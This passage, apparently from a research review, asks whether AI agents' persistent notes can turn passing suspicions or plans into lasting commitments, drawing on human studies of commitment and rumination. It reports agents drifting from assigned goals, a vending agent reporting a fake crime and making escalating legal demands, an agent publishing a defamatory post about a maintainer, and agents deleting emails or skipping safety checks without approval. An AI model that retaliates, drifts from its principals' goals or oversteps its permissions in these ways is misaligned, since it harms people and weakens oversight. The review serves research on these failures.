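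They thought the pad kept students from misremembering their first answer after they saw the others', and that writing the answer down made it "less tentative and less subject to change". The first answer was nearly always right here, so sticking to it helped.

Giving in could also become a habit. Students who started with the harder series, judging the lines from memory, copied an average of 5.71 errors over both series, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view.

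### Putting more money into a failing choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students gave a failing product line far more money if they had picked it themselves, which Staw called escalation of commitment. The 240 students played the role of a manager. Some chose which of two product lines would get $10 million for development, and others learned that someone else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines.

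The usual explanation for why people stick to a failing decision is self-justification. According to Whyte (1993), people want to prove to themselves and others that they are competent, so they try to make the earlier decision succeed. Other people may encourage this. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, people put more trust in decision-makers who stuck to a failing course (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021, *Staying the course*). In related work by Umphres (2020), participants also rated such decision-makers as more competent and warmer.

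Staw's result has not replicated well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, who gave more money to whichever line was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. A preregistered repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), which used the methods of experimental economics, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment. The effect may be real but limited to certain conditions.

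Staw's students had to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues dropped that step from their Polish study because it might improve memory and so confound the result. Their failed replication therefore can't show whether writing down the reasons produced the original effect. This matters a lot for agents' notes, because an agent that records why it chose a plan is doing what Staw's students did.

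Effort already spent might also make people persist. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. 23% of them kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they already own. The evidence is weaker for mental effort, where Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to find the effect.

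A new session that reads an old plan is more like a manager who takes over a project than one who started it. Earlier work reviewed in *Vicarious entrapment* found that people escalate less when they aren't personally responsible for the original decision. In the paper's own experiments, however, people did escalate someone else's failing decision if they felt a psychological connection with that person. A heading such as "your notes from earlier sessions" might suggest such a connection to a model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

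### Remembering a choice as better than it was

People also come to remember what they think they chose more favourably. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, asked 80 students to choose between two options in five situations, such as two cars or two flatmates. The two options had equal numbers of good and bad features. Two days later, the students had to say which option they had picked and which option each feature belonged to.

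Fifty students misremembered at least one of their own choices. In those cases, they attributed more good features to the option they believed they had chosen than to the one they had actually chosen. This was also true of good features that neither option had.

Belief might not be the cause in this experiment, because a student who happened to remember one car's good points could have concluded that it was the car they chose. To deal with this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they "reminded" students, a week after the choice, which option they had picked. Some of the reminders were false. Students' memories favoured the option named in the reminder, whether or not the reminder was true, and the flattering memories were more vivid.

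The false reminder is the closest thing in this literature to a wrong memory entry, because the students' beliefs about their past came from a line of text and the rest of their memory adjusted to fit. People can also show the bias for choices they didn't make. Benney and Henkel, in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, found it when students believed that someone had picked an option in their best interest, but not when they thought the pick was random. The bias seems to depend on assuming that there was a good reason for the choice, and a model may well treat anything in its notes as having a good reason behind it. The effect looks solid among people, since *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of this research, found no study of this kind of error that had tested for the bias without finding it.

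### The artefact in free-choice studies

A related claim is that choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two as a gift, and rate them all again. The rating of the chosen product rose and that of the rejected one fell. Researchers repeated this free-choice design for decades, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the design could produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed.

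Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 5. She then picks the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the same errors are unlikely to recur, and on average she will give a 6 and a 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 although her liking hasn't changed, and her choice only revealed a preference the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap still appeared, even though the choice came too late to cause it.

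Later studies avoided this problem. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people believe they were choosing between holiday destinations they couldn't see, so their choices could not reflect existing preferences. People still came to prefer the destination they believed they had picked. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact and found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but by less than the older studies implied.

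The same problem arises in studies of agents, because an agent that writes a suspicious note and then acts suspiciously might have acted that way without the note.

### Saying something and coming to believe it

The best-known study of self-persuasion is by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated the tasks from −5 to +5.

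| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

Festinger explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitude. A student paid twenty dollars has a good enough reason to lie, but a student paid one dollar doesn't, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. Psychologists call this kind of experiment induced compliance. Later versions usually have participants write an essay against their own view instead of lying, and vary how free they feel to refuse.

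*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 4,900 participants across 39 laboratories were asked to write an essay, either against their own views or on a neutral topic. Compared with writing on a neutral topic, arguing against their own views shifted people's attitudes towards the position they had argued for. But the shift was no larger when the instructions stressed that they were free to refuse, although dissonance theory predicts that it would be. The paper concludes that the results cast doubt on the paradigm as evidence for dissonance. Defenders of the theory have asked for broader methods, and *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* turns to evidence from military conscription, fraternity hazing and prophetic groups.

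For agents, the finding that held up matters more than the one that failed. People's views moved towards what they had written whether or not they felt responsible for it, so the effect may not require discomfort, and a model could show it without having anything like dissonance. Oddly, GPT-4o did respond to being offered a choice in Lehr's experiments, so its behaviour fits the theory better than people's does.

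In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes found an effect known as "saying is believing". Students read about a man whose behaviour could be seen as either persistent or stubborn. They then described him in writing to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The descriptions leaned towards the recipient's opinion. When the students later recalled the original text, their memory leaned the same way, and so did their own liking for the man. Students who knew the recipient's opinion but wrote no description didn't show this shift.

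In later experiments by Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues, the bias in memory largely went away when writers adapted the description to earn money, or when the reader belonged to a group the writers didn't identify with. People seem to take on their own slanted wording mainly when they trust the reader they slanted it for.

### Thinking about it, with nothing new to think about

People's opinions can become more extreme just from thinking, without speaking or writing. In experiments that Abraham Tesser reviewed in 1978, participants learned about a likeable or an unlikeable person, then either thought about that person for a short while or did something distracting. Those who thought about the person rated the likeable one more favorably and the unlikeable one less favorably than those who were distracted. Tesser proposed that people think using a schema, a set of ideas about what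 goes with what. They come up with further thoughts that fit their first impression and reinterpret whatever doesn't fit.

Tesser's participants received no new information, so this is the human finding closest to amplification. It also suggests how amplification might arise in an agent. Rereading "the maintainer may be rejecting my patches without reading them" may do little by itself. But an agent that reasons about the line for several paragraphs could produce five more reasons to believe it, and those reasons would go into its next note as if they were findings.

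People will give reasons for choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice, and some pointed to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

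Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick clipboard to reverse two of each person's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and more than half argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. In a 2018 study of political opinions by Strandberg and colleagues, false answers shifted people's attitudes for up to a week, and the shift was larger if people had explained the false answer.

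These surveys probably capture mostly opinions that people didn't hold firmly, but a tentative conclusion in an agent's notes isn't a firm opinion either.

### Going over a grievance

Susan Nolen-Hoeksema studied rumination mainly in relation to depression. She and Jannay Morrow happened to survey 137 students about their moods and habits two weeks before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Students who tended to ruminate had more symptoms of depression ten days and seven weeks after the earthquake, even allowing for how depressed they had been before it.

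A survey can't rule out that some third trait causes both rumination and depression, so Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow ran an experiment in 1993. People spent eight minutes either ruminating on their own feelings and character or thinking about neutral things such as places and objects. Moderately depressed people became more depressed after ruminating and less depressed after thinking about neutral things. Neither task changed the mood of people who weren't depressed.

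In a study of anger by Brad Bushman (2002), 600 students wrote an essay and got it back with insulting comments, supposedly from another participant. One group then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and a third sat quietly for two minutes. The students could then blast the other person with loud noise. Those who had thought about the person who insulted them were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive. Dwelling on the insult can explain the difference between the first two groups, but physical exertion alone can't, since both hit the bag.

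People with grievances are often told to write them down, and there is evidence that this can help. James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall (1986) had 46 students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive days. Over the following months, those who wrote about both the facts of a painful experience and their feelings about it visited the student health centre less often than those who wrote about trivial things. The average benefit is small. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies, Joanne Frattaroli found a correlation of 0.075 between such writing and later improvement, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

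What people write seems to matter more than whether they write. Michael McCullough and colleagues (2006) asked 304 students to think of someone who had hurt them. Students who wrote about a benefit they had gained from the experience became more forgiving, but those who wrote about how bad it had been were no more forgiving than students who wrote about something unrelated. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2005) found that people who asked themselves why they had been angry felt less angry if they looked at the event as an outside observer would. David Sbarra and colleagues (2013) found that recently separated people who ruminated a lot recovered more slowly if they wrote about their feelings than if they wrote a plain account of their day.

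Bushman's students kept thinking about the insult as it first struck them, whereas the people who benefited from writing mostly came to understand what had happened differently. The writers also stopped after writing a few times, and people in these studies aren't normally asked to reread their pages every morning. An agent does roughly that kind of rereading when its software loads a note at the start of every session.

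### Which ingredients an agent has

| Ingredient | Where it matters in people | Counterpart in a model reading its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of having chosen | Memory for choices, choice blindness | Yes, because the note supplies it |
| Extra supporting thoughts | Mere thought, choice blindness | Yes, if the model reasons about the note |
| An audience | Written judgements, "saying is believing", escalation | Often when writing, seldom when reading |
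| Effort | Sunk costs, with mixed evidence | None carries over, but a note can mention it |
| Arousal | Anger | No bodily arousal; the effect of angry wording is unknown |
| A self-image to protect | Escalation, dissonance | Unknown |

The effect of recalling a choice carries over to agents most easily, because people only had to believe they had made the choice. Henkel and Mather used a reminder to create that belief, and Johansson used a photograph. An agent that reads "I decided to send patches to the other maintainer" gets the same kind of information. It has no memory of its own that could contradict the entry, so it is worse off than the students, some of whom noticed the trick.

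Audience effects seem to apply only partly to agents. Suppose a user is annoyed with a maintainer, and the agent words its note to suit the user, as Higgins's students did for their audience. The next session loads the slanted note with no sign that the user was annoyed. A person, unlike the agent, could in principle remember having been tactful and correct for it, although the students mostly didn't. But a later session usually has nobody watching who would think less of it for changing its mind, and Deutsch and Gerard found that much of the effect of writing down a judgment came from the thought of someone watching.

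The effort and arousal from one session don't carry over to the next, but written notes can reproduce some of their effects. If a note includes the phrase "after three days of work on this approach", the model could imitate the persistence of people who have spent three days on a plan, because it has learned from human writing how they tend to talk. It could do this even though it has no loss of its own to regret. An angry note could similarly set the tone for what follows, as the slanted essays did for GPT-4o's ratings. Whether either effect is large enough to change what an agent does is an open question.

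The role of self-image is the hardest to settle, because models' preference for answers in their own turn could come from patterns in their training text rather than a wish to look competent. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how embarrassing the mistake is. A model with a self-image to protect should defend a note more stubbornly when the error was careless than when anyone would have made it. The difference should be small if the model is merely continuing the text in front of it.

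### Remembering having been unsure

People have one protection that agents lack. Someone who rereads "the maintainer doesn't read patches" in their diary may remember that they wrote it in a temper and weren't really sure. An agent in a new session has only the written entry, so it can't recall a doubt that the entry leaves out.

This protection isn't very reliable, because people's doubts predictably fade without their noticing. Umphres proposes that people's confidence in their earlier judgements grows with hindsight because they forget the evidence against those judgements more readily than the evidence for them. Deutsch and Gerard assumed something similar when they credited the pad with stopping students from distorting their first answers.

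If an agent stores "31% likely, based on one patch closed after two minutes", it will find exactly that a year later unless the software changes the line. A person who once felt about 31% sure, however, will probably remember having known all along. An agent that writes down its doubts can therefore have a better record of them than most people do.

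## Whether stored plans and grievances harden in the same way

An agent that stores "31% likely, based on one patch" keeps that figure only as long as later sessions leave the line alone. The argument that notes could turn a passing thought into a standing commitment assumes that they won't, and it runs as follows:

1. In one session, a model reasons tentatively about a plan, or about a wrong it suspects someone has done to it.
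2. It saves the thought, and the entry leaves out some of the doubt.
3. A later session reads the entry as settled.
4. That session acts on the entry and adds the result to the notes.
5. After enough rounds, the agent has an aim that no single session would have adopted from the original evidence.

Nobody disputes that models form plans and suspicions in passing. The evidence for the other steps in the loop is much stronger for facts and task rules than for plans and grievances.

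| Step | Facts and task rules | Plans and grievances |
|---|---|---|
| The entry loses the doubt | Good evidence: most weakly sourced claims that reached memory in Zhan's tests looked authoritative there | Nobody has measured it |
| A later session treats the entry as settled | Good evidence: Kwon's agents granted access because of a false clearance in memory | Some evidence, but from full transcripts and not from notes |
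| The session acts on the entry and the record grows | Some evidence: in Cerruti's tests, memory writers turned the agent's own log into permissions | Single cases with nothing to compare them with |
| The agent ends up somewhere no single session would have gone | Some evidence: unauthorised actions became much more common when Cerruti's writers updated memory piece by piece | None |

An agent can reach the last step without making a big leap in any session. Suppose it goes from neutrality to a public attack on a maintainer in four moves: it notes a suspicion, asks a pointed question, complains to the project and then publishes. Suppose also that it has a 10% chance of making each next move, a number invented for illustration. An agent without memory has to make all four moves in one session, which happens once in 10,000 sessions. An agent whose notes preserve each move, and which makes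 at most one per session, gets there after 40 sessions on average. If each session also has a 20% chance of ending with the agent dropping the matter entirely, the average rises to 400.

This assumes that a session picks up exactly where the last one stopped. If every session would refuse to publish regardless of what its notes contained, the attack would never happen.

### How plans and grievances differ from factual errors

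A wrong file path soon produces an error message, but plans and beliefs about people's motives seldom meet a result that settles them.

Plans are also already written as instructions. "The maintainer prefers small patches" affects behaviour only once the model works out what to do about it, but "send patches to the other maintainer" names the next action. Carrying out a plan also has effects that remain after the agent drops it, such as an order, a purchase or a published post.

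People, unlike an online service, also react to how an agent behaves, so if an agent with a stored grievance asks a pointed question, a curt answer can seem to confirm the grievance. Similarly, when a user praises an agent's new direction, the praise goes into the record as a reason to continue.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Later messages pushed the agent towards a rival goal, such as profit, through news of competitors doing well and emails from clients complaining. Once an agent had strayed, the researchers also showed it articles praising the new strategy, to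 reinforce the drift.

The main score measures how much less of its budget an agent puts into stocks that fit its goal when it is under pressure than when it is not. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ran from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

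A second setting is closer to an agent with an old plan. The prompt told the agent to temporarily pursue one goal as a means to another, then switch back. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed almost no drift after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents drifted more by keeping the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones, so the temporary plan persisted mostly because they failed to undo it.

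Arike and colleagues then tested what in the history caused the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length produced much less drift, so length explains little. Replacing the model's past replies with random strings produced more drift as the strings accumulated. The researchers take this as only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test also scores an agent that copies nonsense as fully drifted, because it can't use its trading tools, even though it hasn't adopted any other goal.

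At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers asked the model what its goal was. The models that drifted most also misstated their goal most often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. An agent's closing note would probably contain much the same answer, so the next session could start with the wrong goal stated explicitly, but nobody has tested this.

### Continuing from a drifted history

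In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then gave these models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps, still under pressure. The same system prompt stated the right goal throughout. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Thinking models resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

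When the inherited history included a temporary goal that had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. An agent can therefore state its current goal correctly while most of its holdings still follow a predecessor's plan.

The test most relevant to self-conditioning used each model's own history. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, though Sonnet switched reliably with thinking turned on. The researchers ran this test because models may favour their own output. But they didn't repeat it with another model's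 history, so the results don't show whether it mattered that the models had written the history themselves, or only that it contained 15 steps of profit-seeking.

Obedience to the system prompt didn't explain which models resisted drift. In a separate test where a user message contradicted the goal in the system prompt, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family, but it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user in that test, yet they switched goals easily in the reversal test.

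The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. Every model except Qwen largely recovered after inheriting a history that had drifted under this pressure. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading. Ambiguity also mattered in the trading simulation, where GPT-5-mini drifted until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the agent already held.

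These are the best experiments on whether an agent continues an aim that it finds in its context, and some models did. But the history of an agent drifting under pressure came from a single GPT-4o mini run, and the models received dozens of actions to copy. A one-line note gives a model far less to imitate than a transcript does, but it also leaves out the events that led to the drift.

### The vending machine agents

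*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered stock by email and a sub-agent filled the machine. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But all the models had runs that failed, usually after the agent made the small mistake of assuming that a delivery had arrived on the morning of the expected date, when it came later in the day.

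In Sonnet's shortest run, the model wrongly decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then took routine events as further support for that conclusion. It treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and emailed the FBI to report a cyber financial crime. When the software sent its standard reminder to continue the mission, Sonnet logged this as attempted access to a terminated business.

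Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to a grievance. It checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without shipping anything. It emailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50 and calling the supplier's reply deliberately evasive.

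The rolling history is a likelier cause of this than saved notes. Backlund and Petersson don't show that saved notes caused any of it, and Sonnet never retrieved the long daily summaries it wrote in its scratchpad. Haiku's context filled up after 32 days on average, and in the email with the one-second deadline it complains of 77 days of fees. By then the order itself had probably dropped out of its context, so Haiku was reading mostly its own recent demands. Nobody tested this, for example by replacing those emails with neutral ones.

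Some agents also recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, and it went back to selling. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since extended it to a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026). The old breakdowns may therefore be a poor guide to how current agents behave.

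### False goals in a Pokémon game

Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue most closely matches the argument, because the text that went wrong was a list of goals. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that connected the model to the game. The software replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model maintained three main goals and several secondary ones, so each stretch of play depended on text from earlier stretches, much as a session depends on notes.

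Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, quotes Google's team, which made the model but didn't run the agent, on what happened when a false belief got into the agent's goals. The agent became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals", a problem the team calls context poisoning. The team names stored text as the cause, but its account describes a pattern in the runs. A firmer test would have corrected the goals list in a copy of the same game and compared the two.

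Every 25 turns, the software had a second instance of Gemini check for hallucinations and other errors. But it was the same model reading the same context, so it was likely to share the player's mistakes.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a patch to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the agent linked to the post in its response to the closure.

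The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. OpenClaw defines an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. The version that Rathbun's anonymous operator published contains instructions to stop hedging and to read the agent's files each session because they are its memory. It also includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "This file is yours to evolve." The operator switched between models from several companies, so the agent's continuity came more from its files than from any one model.

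Text the agent wrote itself could therefore have caused the attack, but nobody has shown that it did. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added them over many sessions. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He thinks the operator most likely supplied several of the lines and the agent edited the file further.

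The timing is evidence against a slowly hardening grievance. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, that the attack came 8 hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. The patch falls within the same stretch, so at most 8 hours passed between the patch and the attack. If stored text played a part, it probably expressed a general readiness to fight, not an old complaint about this maintainer.

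The agent's second post looks more like the start of a standing commitment. It listed what the agent had learned, including "Gatekeeping is real" and "Fight back". The agent had amplified one closed patch into a set of general lessons. Its operator had told it to blog often and reflect on improvements, so it was more or less following instructions when it wrote the list. If later sessions had loaded and followed that list, the agent would have had a policy of retaliation. Instead it apologised, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

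### A file of past corrections

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialist agents. One agent's notes loaded at the start of every session, and over some twenty sessions its status file turned into a log of its mistakes and corrections. The person in charge kept noticing that this agent was hesitant and defensive, and coaching didn't help. The report's explanation is a loop in which the agent reads about its failures, behaves more tentatively, receives another correction and logs it.

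The business's report stresses that it ran no controlled comparison, so the longer log may not have caused the hesitation. An agent with a harder job would make more mistakes, collect a longer log and have better reasons to hesitate. The business could have told the two explanations apart by emptying the file for a random half of the agent's sessions.

### Three objections

Models can give way to pushback. Kumaran's models put too much weight on opposing advice, and Rathbun apologised within days. But this protects an agent only if someone pushes back. Nobody argues against a plan the agent keeps private, and an agent that avoids a maintainer won't hear the maintainer's side. An agent may also concede in words and keep its plan, as happened with the models that named the right goal but kept the old stocks. In the four-move example, a 20% chance of dropping the matter makes the attack take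 ten times as long to arrive, but it still arrives 25 times as fast as it would without memory.

Resetting an agent is also easy. Anyone can delete a file, and the next session will start without the grievance. Human rumination has no equivalent cure. But someone has to notice the problem and find every place the text survives. At the calligraphy business, one agent's session notes were down to 2 kilobytes after a clear-out, but its status file had grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions. A partial reset can fail. In Menon's reversal test, rewriting the system prompt didn't change Qwen's behavior while the old transcript remained. Deleting notes doesn't withdraw a published post or an angry email either.

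The third objection is that the agent may be acting out a story that its prompt suggests. Sonnet's last messages in the vending run invoked the laws of physics, and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated its own despair in the third person. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". A model that continues text in a familiar genre could produce all of this without having a grievance. Shambaugh replies that it doesn't matter whether a burglar is a career criminal or only trying out the lifestyle. That is true for the victim, but it doesn't explain what caused the agent's behavior.

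Even if an agent is only playing a role set by its prompt, its saved notes are part of that prompt. If it saves "Fight back" and later sessions keep reading the same file, the role could harden into a commitment without any lasting resentment. The remedy depends on who wrote the instruction. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", deleting the agent's own notes would leave the cause in place. If the agent wrote it, earlier versions of SOUL.md would show when the line appeared and what had just happened. Shambaugh asked for that history, but the operator published only the final text.

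## Whether good commitments harden as readily as bad ones

The loop that could turn a suspicion into a policy should also work on a resolution to behave well. Suppose the coding agent deletes a branch, a separate copy of the project for trying out changes, that contains a colleague's unfinished work. The user restores the branch and complains, and the agent writes in its notes, "I should ask before deleting branches". If later sessions ask every time without reviewing what happened, the note is a standing commitment in the same sense as "the maintainer doesn't read patches", and the user is glad of it.

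If good and bad notes harden alike, any measure that weakens stored conclusions, such as a general warning to distrust memory, also weakens the agent's good habits.

### Restrictions bind as tightly as permissions

Most of the mechanisms in the loop don't depend on what a note recommends. A model that imitates its earlier turns will imitate the considerate turns too, and a prompt that asks for short, flat facts can lead it to drop "probably" from a resolution as well as from an accusation. Losing the hedge may even help. For example, "I should probably ask before deleting branches that other people use" could become "always ask before deleting branches", which is broader than the agent meant but does little harm at first.

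Kwon tested whether the direction of a false note matters. The agents that gave Alice too much access might just have tended to approve requests, so Kwon reversed the error, making Alice an admin while the agent's memory listed her as a viewer. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that the agents refused.

| Wording of the false note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
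|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat, falsely attributed to an official record | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "probably only a viewer" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% and the 81% of wrong grants in the main test both reflect complete obedience, because the other 19% of requests in the main test needed an owner's clearance. The 100% presumably covers only requests above a viewer's level, since an agent that believed Alice was a viewer would still let her open viewer-level files.

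The results for hedged notes are less symmetrical. GPT-4o mini wrongly granted 40% of requests when the note called Alice "probably" an admin, about half of what it could have granted, but it treated "probably only a viewer" as certain. Refusing when in doubt is often sensible, though this agent could have escalated the request, as Sonnet and Llama did.

Kwon's reversal is evidence that a reader follows a restrictive note as closely as a permissive one. It is weaker evidence about how good notes compare with bad ones, because both notes were false and no session rewrote either of them.

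### What training protects

Developers train models to be careful and civil, which is a reason to expect good commitments to last longer than bad ones. Repeated rewriting moves a note towards what the model would have written anyway, so a note to ask before acting should survive better than one that calls a maintainer hostile.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how well careful habits hold up when a note conflicts with them. In the first session, a user gave Claude one of 20 trivial coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file, and objected when Claude asked for confirmation. Claude finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session with the note loaded, Claude received a simulated request with far more at stake, such as a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

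Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of scenarios. The notes came from coding chores but had about as large an effect in everyday tasks. So training gave these models a cautious default, and a remark about a trivial file was often enough to override it. The notes went through only one round of writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether that default would prevail over fifty rounds.

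People also choose which notes to keep. Someone reviewing an agent's memory would probably delete "Fight back" and keep "ask before deleting branches", but the notes that sound bad are not always the ones that cause harm. Sonnet wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which looks like an ordinary preference. A model that judged 599 of the notes rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

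Self-attribution bias should harden bad commitments more than good ones, since Khullar's models overrated broken patches more than working ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because good patches already score well and can't be overrated by much. The bias is also probably weak for notes.

### Limits that get lost

"Ask before deleting branches" limits whatever else the agent is doing, while "send patches to the other maintainer" gives it the next step. A model summarising unfinished work has a more obvious reason to keep the next step than the limit.

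*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a failure like that of the email agent that lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. A user asked for deletion suggestions and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." Compaction dropped that condition and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten without approval. On one of the paper's test sets, summaries kept at most 28.6% of such side conditions. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction also silently deletes safety rules, and that an attacker can manipulate it into deleting them.

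Neither result includes a comparison with plans. The closest comparison is in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), where models in long conversations gradually stopped obeying prohibitions but kept following instructions to add something to each reply. Self-conditioning may be one reason, since each correct addition stays in the transcript as an example to copy, while obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example. The paper gives more weight to another explanation, that an early prohibition competes for the model's attention with an ever longer conversation. It argues that imitation alone doesn't explain why the decay grew with length and differed between models.

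If imitation plays some part, the wording of a commitment could affect how readily it hardens. An agent that follows "Before deleting a branch, list its unmerged changes and ask" logs an action each time, which a model can record when it later consolidates the log. If the agent instead refrains from deleting anything without logging it, the model has no action to record.

The branch note came from a user's correction, and such corrections often fail to carry over. *TellOnce* (2026) built a test from real cases in which people had corrected coding agents. Agents that used Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the applicable checks on users' preferences. Those violations could include cases where the memory never stored the correction as well as cases where the agent had it and ignored it.

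To test storing and acting separately, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, planted 1,000 preferences in simulated chat histories and tested each one twice, once with a direct question and once with a situation where it should matter. An agent might correctly answer that the user has a pollen allergy and then ignore the allergy when planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on no more than two thirds of the preferences they could recall, and results were worst for health and therapy preferences. An agent could similarly recite its rule about branches and still delete one if it doesn't notice that the rule applies to a routine clean-up.

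Restrictions seem to be weaker when a summary has to preserve them or when an agent has to recognise that they apply. In Kwon's refusals, a restriction held every time, but Kwon put it directly in a short prompt, and each decision depended on it.

### Benchmarks of useful and harmful memory

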